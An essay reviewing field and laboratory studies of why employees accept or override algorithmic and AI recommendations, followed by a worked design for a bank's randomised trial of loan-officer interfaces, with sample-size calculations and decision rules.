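Readable information did increase use at the fashion retailer Zara, but it was information about results. In *Believing in Analytics* (2023), Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied software that recommended prices for clearance sales. A trial in two countries in 2008 had raised clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent. Zara then introduced the software elsewhere but let each country's manager overrule it. In the winter sales of 2010, managers in countries where Zara owned the shops accepted 61.0 per cent of its prices, and franchise managers accepted 46.4 per cent.

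Before they had the software, managers cut a price if the stock looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sales. Many carried on doing so, a case of status quo bias. The software recommended prices to maximise revenue, which can mean leaving some stock unsold. Its median recommendation was no price cut, while the managers' median cut was about 20 per cent. Managers were more likely to overrule the software the longer a product's stock would last at the current rate of sale.

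Zara made two changes to the screen. In summer 2011 it began to show the figure the software was maximising:

Revenue score = clearance revenue ÷ value of the initial stock at full price

In summer 2012 it added the manager's own score for the same product group in the same week of the previous year. A manager may not know whether a score of 45 is good, but she can see that it is better than last year's 41.

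Showing the score alone had no significant effect. After Zara added the comparison, franchise managers accepted about 9.5 percentage points more of the recommendations, relative to managers of Zara's own shops. In the simplest calculation, acceptance rose by about 8 points at franchises and fell by about 1.5 points in countries where Zara runs its own shops.

| Acceptance before the comparison appeared | Change among franchise managers |
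|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of managers | +15.3 points |
| Second quarter | +5.5 points |
| Third quarter | No significant change |
| Highest quarter | −4.7 points |

The comparison probably helped the most reluctant managers less than this table suggests. Managers who accept unusually few or unusually many prices in one season are likely to be closer to the average in the next, even if nothing changes. The average gain is more convincing, because Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca did not select franchises for having had an unusual season. But the managers of Zara's own shops are an imperfect comparison group, because they had helped design the new screens, which every manager received at the same time.

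The researchers followed managers through seven sales seasons, four of them with the comparison on screen. Because the study lasted far longer than a laboratory session, it is the best evidence here that an interface change can have a lasting effect on use. It is weaker evidence about trust, since managers may have come to trust the software more, or they may have trusted its forecasts all along and only now begun to aim for revenue instead of selling all their stock.

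### Where overriding pays

Greater use of automation is worthwhile only if the software makes better decisions than the people who override it. Kesavan and Kushwaha tested this at a car parts retailer in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020). Merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent on average. The losses came from mature and declining products, while overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing.

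If the retailer had persuaded its merchants to trust the software completely, it would have gained on mature products and lost on growing ones. It could do better by letting the software handle mature products alone and still letting merchants override it on growing ones. Part of the range would then be automated end to end, whether or not the merchants trusted the software.

Overrides can also be a sign that the software is missing something. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* examined 19,417 product-and-shop combinations at five supermarkets, where managers consistently changed the orders that an automated system proposed. The researchers note that managers may do this because their incentives differ from the system's goal of minimising costs, or because they think the system is wrong. They used the managers' changes to devise a way to improve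 the system. Treating the changes as distrust and trying to persuade managers to stop making them would have lost that information.

People sometimes do better than automation overall. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where analysts received their lists of cases at random from either a manager or an algorithm. The share of cases completed on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm. Separately, giving some cases a suggested completion date raised timely completion by about 4 points. Here the managers' judgement was worth keeping, and suggesting a date was more useful than automating the assignment.

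*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes field research in which employees based about 38 per cent of their messages on an AI's suggestions. Like an agreement fraction, this figure does not show whether they followed the right suggestions.

### Pay, workload and support

Zara's managers earned more when they brought in more revenue, yet they overruled software that had raised revenue in its trial. Paying staff for results encourages them to use such a tool only if they already believe it will help them, so trust in the tool's performance probably matters here.

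Pay incentives were also not enough to get staff at a Japanese drinks company to follow an algorithm's advice. *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, by Kawaguchi, describes an experiment in which the staff who stock the company's vending machines received weekly advice from an algorithm about which drinks to put in each one. The algorithm increased revenue in simulations but not in the field, because on average staff did not follow it, according to a summary by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2023). Staff had incentives to increase sales, but told the researcher that they didn't follow the advice mainly because it meant extra work, according to an earlier summary (HKUST, 2022).

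This is a problem of integration, or how well a tool fits into the rest of the job. Changing the drinks in a machine takes effort, and explaining the algorithm would not reduce it. An office clerk faces a similar obstacle when a recommendation appears in one program but has to be carried out in another. End-to-end automation could remove this obstacle because the software carries out its own recommendations, though not when the work is physical.

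Kawaguchi also asked some workers to predict how new drinks would sell, and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting point. These workers then followed its advice slightly more. High performers had been the most likely to ignore the algorithm, but became more likely than others to follow it once it included their forecasts. This resembles Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people choose a model more often if they can adjust its output a little. Asking for workers' input before the algorithm makes its recommendation, as Kawaguchi did, would suit end-to-end automation better than letting them adjust the output afterwards. For example, a bank could ask officers which local employers are shrinking and give that information to the software, without holding each application for approval.

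Training and help from managers may matter too, but the evidence from 2026 is weaker. In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index report* (2026), culture, managers' support and practices for developing staff accounted for twice as much of AI's reported impact as individual effort. Microsoft, which sells AI tools to employers, relied on self-reports from 20,000 people who already used AI, so the result may not apply to those who avoid it.

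### A period of compulsory use

In 2019, sales staff at a large online education company in China had a tool that matched prospective students with teachers for a trial lesson. They used it for only about 20 per cent of these students, mostly those they thought unlikely to sign up. *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, by Cao, Hu and colleagues, describes a three-week experiment in which the company put 171 staff into three groups. One group had to use the tool, another could not use it, and the third could choose.

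Staff who had to use the tool used it 15.8 percentage points more over the following month, and the increase did not fade during that time, according to Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*.

The researchers think staff had misjudged the tool because of how they used it. Suppose promising students sign up 30 per cent of the time and unpromising ones 10 per cent, whoever picks the teacher. A salesperson who keeps the promising students and gives the tool only unpromising ones will see it succeed a third as often as she does, and will conclude that it is bad. If she has to use it for everyone, she finds that it does about as well as she does and takes less effort.

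Staff whose own sales rose most during the compulsory period tended to use the tool more afterwards, and the control group showed no such pattern. Staff also began to use it on better prospects. If the order to use the tool had only created a habit, later use would be unlikely to depend on results. The researchers only inferred from behaviour that staff's beliefs about the tool had changed, but such a change fits Lee and See's view that people base trust partly on performance.

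On this reading, trust does lead to use, but staff came to trust the tool by using it first, and greater transparency contributed little. Cao et al. show that staff in the compulsory group could no longer see the usual list of teachers. They clicked a button and the algorithm booked someone, so they saw less of the process than before.

The experiment covered only one simple tool, and a month is a short time. A compulsory trial also makes sense only if the tool is good enough to use on real customers. A bank would need to check its software on past applications first, because applicants rejected during the trial don't benefit from what the officer learns. Cao warns in CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* that staff may resist more if they feel pressured and don't know why.

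A mandate that only counts activity may achieve much less. *When Less Is More* (2026) describes a company that gave all its staff access to an AI assistant on 1 March 2025. By the end of the month, 14.8 per cent had tried it. On 31 March the company began requiring 200 queries from each employee, and the number of first-time users rose sharply. But employees could meet the requirement with queries unrelated to their work, such as questions about the weather. The requirement also applied to every branch at once, so there was no comparison group.

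Use can also fall after a good start. In a laboratory experiment, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), between 45 and 86 per cent of participants used a pricing algorithm, depending on the round and the version. Use declined over repeated rounds, particularly when the algorithm set the price itself. It was higher throughout when the algorithm only recommended a price. This is a bad sign for end-to-end automation, though participants in a pricing game have less to gain from saving effort than a busy clerk does.

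### Being seen to rely on AI

Employees may also avoid a system they trust because of what others will think. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers through Upwork to sort images into categories. The freelancers gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. An HR specialist would review their work, and 30 per cent would receive an offer to repeat the job for double the pay. The specialist saw only the accuracy of some workers, but for others also saw how often they had changed an answer to match the AI.

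| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed to match the AI | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers accepted fewer of the AI's recommendations and made more mistakes, so they had not become better at choosing which ones to accept. Because everyone had the same AI and Almog assigned the conditions at random, a difference in the system's quality or transparency cannot explain the result.

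All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge expected accuracy on the same task with the same AI. Telling workers that the specialist knew of their strong record didn't help either. They seem to have feared mainly that relying on AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement. The fear was realistic. When Almog later had returning workers rate each other, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on choosing an accurate partner.

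A bank that records how often each officer accepts the software's recommendations could create the same problem. Officers might reject good recommendations to look independent, or accept bad ones if they think management wants the software to succeed. Either way, the record would be a poor guide to their trust. The bank would remove some of the pressure by showing managers how accurate each officer's final decisions are, but not how often she agreed with the software.

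### The missing experiment

No published field experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given some staff explanations or a chat interface for a workplace agent, withheld them from others, and measured whether staff kept using the agent. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of the IBM group's argument. *Believing in Analytics* covers several years, but it studied a display of results and did not use random assignment. Cao and colleagues' experiment used random assignment and a follow-up, but it varied whether staff had to use the tool.

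Cost is one likely reason. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) notes that randomising teams or offices is very expensive to organise, and that the companies willing to do it tend to be large. Staff take up AI slowly and respond to it in different ways, so a short trial can miss much of the effect. Agents also change quickly, so a company that waits a year for results may have already replaced the product it tested.

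An experiment on pension advice shows why we should test whether trust leads to use. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 participants chose how to invest a pension, received an AI's recommendation and made a final choice. Some also received the AI's rationale. Their final choices were slightly closer to the recommendation than those of the other participants, by 0.030 on the study's scale, but with a standard error of 0.021 this difference could easily be chance. With or without the rationale, participants mostly stayed close to their original choice.

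## Running a trial in one organisation

A bank that wants to know whether a new interface will change how its loan officers work will probably have to run the experiment itself, because the published research doesn't include it. Existing results can help the bank decide what to test, but most come from conditions unlike those in an office, and the differences don't all bias the results in the same direction.

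### Why published results may not carry over

Most participants were students or online workers. According to Raees and Papangelis, people who lack expertise in a task tend to rely more on AI advice, especially as the task gets harder. Loan officers will therefore probably follow the software less than these participants did, whether it is right or wrong.

Many sessions lasted less than an hour. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students for longer. After first using an assistant, 16.9 per cent trusted it less, but after extended use 36.6 per cent did. A short experiment would have missed much of this loss of trust. Trust can also grow, as it did among logistics professionals in a field study cited in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), although they recognised the AI's imperfections.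 A short session could therefore overstate or understate lasting trust. It probably overstates how carefully people check the AI's work, because they pay less attention as they approve more of it.

Participants also had little at stake. Raees and Papangelis report that people over-rely less when a right answer matters more to them, for example when they are writing to their boss rather than labelling the mood of a tweet. Low stakes therefore probably make over-reliance look worse than it would be at work.

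In several experiments the AI was wrong in 30 to 50 per cent of cases. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people caught more failures when automation was less reliable. Officers who see one error a week will probably miss a larger share of errors than participants who saw one every few minutes. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than its reliability warrants. Officers with a very accurate system may therefore also reject more correct advice than the experiments suggest.

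The model in a published experiment is usually out of date by the time a bank reads about it. A newer model should make fewer errors, so the published results may understate the benefit of following its advice. But its explanations for wrong answers may also be more convincing, in which case the results would also understate how much users over-rely on it.

Field experiments avoid most of these problems, but one firm's result can still be a poor predictor of another's. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of them received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into email, documents and meetings. The average share of weeks in which these workers used it ranged from 6.3 per cent at one firm to 75 per cent at another. A worker's firm predicted use better than their industry or earlier work habits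 did.

### How realistic conditions changed one result

An earlier experiment with three professional fraud analysts had found that explanations made their decisions more accurate. Half the transactions in it were fraudulent, and the researchers counted all mistakes equally. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, gave the same analysts new transactions, of which 15 per cent were fraudulent, the actual rate among those the retailer sends for review. They also let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and they measured the money that mistakes would cost:

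Revenue lost = (0.8 × value of legitimate orders blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) ÷ (4 × value of all legitimate orders)

The weights include future purchases. A legitimate order counts as four times its value because the customer will probably buy again. Blocking it costs only 0.8 times its value because many customers pay another way or come back.

| What analysts saw besides the transaction | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
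|---|---|---|---|
| Model's fraud score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Score and SHAP explanation | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Score and LIME explanation | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| Score and randomly chosen features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |

Analysts who saw LIME explanations appeared to be the most accurate but also to cost the most money, because they caught 39 per cent of frauds, compared with 49 per cent for those who saw only the score. These differences were not statistically significant, so LIME may not have cost more. But analysts said they were sure of 36 per cent of their decisions with LIME and 24 per cent with the score alone. A company that measured only confidence would have kept LIME, even though it slowed analysts down and had no proven benefit.

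The trust experiments did not include empty explanations like these random features. Analysts rated the random features as poorer information than real explanations, but performed about as well with either.

### Setting up the trial

The bank compares its current interface with a dashboard and with the same dashboard plus a chat panel. All three show the work of the same system, so that differences in the results come from the interface.

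1. Run the software in the background and record its outputs without acting on them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this "shadow deployment" for high-risk uses. It gives the bank an error rate before any customer is affected.
2. Sort teams into groups of three with similar work and similar present use. Within each group, assign one team to each interface at random.
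3. Measure trust, RAIR, RSR, error cost and use while everyone still has the present interface.
4. Switch on the new interfaces. Give all teams the same amount of training, and let officers choose whether to use the software.
5. Repeat the measurements after one month and after three.

Assigning individual officers would be simpler, but colleagues share screens and tips. In Dillon and colleagues' experiment, some workers in the comparison group obtained Copilot licences, which tends to make a tool's effect look smaller. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing the unit of assignment based on how people influence one another, and monitoring whether participants use the tools they were assigned.

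| Measure | How the bank obtains it |
|---|---|
| Trust | The same questionnaire each time, before officers see the test cases |
| RAIR and RSR | Test cases that officers decide alone, then again with the system's advice |
| Error cost | Mistakes in the test cases, weighted by their cost and by how often they occur in real work |
| Use | Share of officers who chose to let the software finish at least ten applications that month |

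The questionnaire should measure trust with several clear statements. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), an evaluation of an AI system for reviewing research literature, used only one item, about relying on the system "without additional human checking". According to its limitations section, participants may have taken "additional" to mean beyond the compulsory checks, so a high rating did not show that they would skip verification.

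The bank could test officers on 40 past applications, including 12 that the software gets wrong. Since repayment records leave out rejected applicants, senior officers can take as much time as they need to agree on the right decision for each application. If an officer's first decision is right in 60 per cent of cases, about seven cases will count towards her RSR (12 × 0.6) and about eleven towards her RAIR (28 × 0.4). One decision would then move her RSR by about 14 percentage points, so the bank should use the scores to compare interfaces, not to judge individuals. It also needs three sets of cases of similar difficulty, because officers may remember the answers if they see the same cases again, and it should give the sets to officers in different orders.

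The test set contains far more errors than real work, so the bank has to reweight the results:

Error cost per application = share of outputs wrong × share of those accepted × cost per error + share of outputs right × share of those spoiled × cost per error

Suppose officers accept 60 per cent of wrong outputs and spoil 3 per cent of right ones, and every mistake costs 1,000 dollars. On the test set, where 30 per cent of outputs are wrong, the average cost is 180 + 21 = 201 dollars per application. If only 5 per cent are wrong in real work, the average cost falls to 30 + 28.50 = 58.50 dollars. Accepted errors make up 90 per cent of the cost in the test but only about half in real work, so an interface that makes officers more suspicious could look much better in the test than it would be in real work.

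Reweighting cannot correct for officers being more alert during a test. The bank should also plant a few known errors in the live queue, at about the rate errors normally occur, and block the software from acting on them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting such cases to test human oversight. *Human review*, guidance from the British data protection regulator (ICO), similarly suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. The bank should tell staff that it plants errors and won't punish anyone for missing one.

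### How many people the trial needs

Suppose 40 per cent of officers use the software each month and the bank wants to detect a rise to 50 per cent. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the formulas. If every officer's behaviour were independent, the number per interface would be:

People = (z₁ + z₂)² × [P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂)] ÷ (P₂ − P₁)²

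P₁ and P₂ are the two rates of use. The test is at the 5 per cent level, so z₁ is 1.96. The bank also wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80 per cent power), so z₂ is 0.84.

People = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 384

Members of a team tend to behave alike, so ten officers from one team provide less information than ten from different teams. The correction, called the design effect, depends on the team size n and the within-team correlation ρ:

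Design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45

The bank therefore needs about 557 officers per interface (384 × 1.45). That is 56 teams of ten for each interface, or 168 teams in all, before allowing for people who leave.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. *Working conditions of healthcare workers and clients' satisfaction with care*, the plan for another workplace trial, used 0.037, taken from a study of Italian public servants. The bank would need about 512 officers per interface with a correlation of 0.037, and 730 with 0.10. It can estimate its own correlation from existing usage logs. Including each officer's earlier use in the analysis can reduce the number of officers needed.

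The figure of 557 covers one comparison, such as the dashboard with chat against the dashboard alone. Comparing both new interfaces with the present one takes two tests, which raises the chance of a false positive. Testing each comparison at 2.5 per cent would correct for this but require about 675 officers per interface. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a much stricter level of 0.5 per cent for novel causal claims, which would require about 946. A bank has less need for such certainty when choosing a screen it can change later.

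### What a smaller firm can learn

With 60 officers per interface, a firm could reliably detect only a large rise in use, from 40 to about 70 per cent. Rutterford and colleagues warn that the usual formulas underestimate the sample size needed when there are few teams, so even this estimate is optimistic.

A small firm can learn how an interface affects decisions if it randomises cases instead of people. Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts, so they assigned 500 transactions at random to each condition. But the analysts saw the conditions in a fixed order, which mixed the effect of each display with that of practice. A firm could better separate these effects by alternating the interfaces.

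By the same formula, the firm needs roughly 94 decisions per interface in which the officer was right at first and the system was wrong (7.84 × 0.48 ÷ 0.04) to detect a fall in RSR from 0.6 to 0.4. If officers are right at first on 60 per cent of the system's errors, they must see about 157 errors per interface. Ten officers could share these, each seeing about 16 among some 52 applications per interface. The result would apply mainly to those ten people, and their decisions are not fully independent, but the firm could detect a serious fall in RSR within a few weeks.

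This design cannot show whether people will keep using the software. To find that out, the firm can offer the new interface to everyone, record voluntary use for three months and interview those who stop. Without a comparison group, the firm won't know how much of any change the interface caused, but it may learn why officers stopped, for example because the chat was slow or the software rejected their regular customers.

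### Results that can mislead

Trust can rise while RSR falls, as in the invented example of the loan officer. Only the test cases and planted errors will show this.

Use can also rise because managers demand it. At the company in *When Less Is More* that required 200 queries a month, 12 per cent of active users' monthly totals were exactly 200, and 5 per cent were above 220. Queries surged towards the end of the month, and 31 per cent were repeated or unrelated to work. Some branches later lowered the target to 100. Their staff each sent about 29 fewer queries a month than staff at branches that had not yet lowered it, and roughly 90 per cent of the drop was in repeated or off-task queries. Sales staff sold 7 per cent more, although the sales data covered only eight branches.

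Usage totals that cluster at a target, a rush before the deadline and trivial tasks are signs that a mandate is driving use. Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) reports that Amazon warned its engineers in October 2026 against "tokenmaxxing", or inflating their AI use to look productive. A bank should therefore not set a usage target during the trial.

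Approvals given in seconds suggest that officers have stopped reading. The bank needs to measure how long an officer has the case open, because the time between its arrival and her decision can be misleading. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent and their requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Yet the median time from submission to review increased from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, perhaps because work was waiting longer in a queue. Approvals may have risen because the reviewers became careless or because the code improved. Planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them can distinguish between these explanations.

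When an interface is new, use may start high and then fade. In Dillon and colleagues' experiment, weekly use of Copilot peaked at 55 per cent when workers first got access and settled at around 37 per cent in the final two months. Users already know the present interface, so a bank that stopped measuring after one month could credit the new one with a gain that would soon disappear. If use is still falling at three months, the bank should keep measuring.

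Updating the model during the trial can change the system being tested. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared versions of language models that grade essays and found that how harshly they graded changed in all five comparisons, with no consistent direction. The provider may also update a model without changing its name. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) counts such an update as a new version, along with an edited prompt, an upgraded tool or a changed threshold.

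The bank should keep all of these unchanged throughout the trial if its supplier allows it. It should also run the same few dozen applications through the system every night and check whether the answers change. If an update is unavoidable, all teams should get it on the same day, and the bank should analyse the periods before and after it separately. An update to the language model behind the chat needs particular care because it affects only one of the three groups.

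### Keeping, changing or dropping the interface

The bank should write its decision rules before it sees any results. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) distinguishes success measures, which must improve, from guardrail measures, which must not get worse by more than a set margin. In this trial, use is the success measure, and RSR and error cost are the guardrails.

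Suppose the bank will tolerate a fall in RSR of up to 0.05. The trial measures a fall of 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 0.06 to a rise of 0.02. The fall is not statistically significant, but the interface still fails the guardrail because the true fall could be larger than 0.05. Without this rule, almost any interface would pass a small trial, because small trials seldom detect a significant fall.

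Requiring several passes also makes the trial more likely to reject a good interface. If a good interface has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has only a 51 per cent chance of passing all three (0.8³). Raising the chance to 95 per cent for each of the two guardrail tests increases this to 72 per cent, but requires more test cases or more people.

| Result after three months | Decision |
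|---|---|
| Use is clearly higher, and RSR and error cost stay within their limits | Keep the interface |
| Use is unchanged, but error cost is clearly lower and RSR is within its limit | Keep it if the saving exceeds the cost of running it and of officers' extra time |
| Use is higher, but RSR has fallen beyond its limit | Change it, for example by adding warnings about unusual values, and test again |
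| Error cost has risen beyond its limit | Drop it, even if trust and use are higher |
| Use, error cost and time show no worthwhile gain | Drop it and keep the cheaper interface |
| The confidence intervals are too wide to decide | Extend the trial, or keep the present interface |

Trust is not in the table because it helps explain a result but should not decide it. If trust rises but use does not, for example, something other than a lack of trust is probably limiting use.

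The chat panel has to perform better than both the present interface and the dashboard alone. If it only matches the dashboard, the bank should choose the dashboard, which is cheaper to run.

Some results should end a trial early. The bank could decide in advance to withdraw an interface if officers miss more than a set share of planted errors, or after a single loss above a set amount. It should keep the old interface working until the trial ends, so that teams can return to it the same day. After a model update, it should rerun the test cases before assuming the decision still holds.
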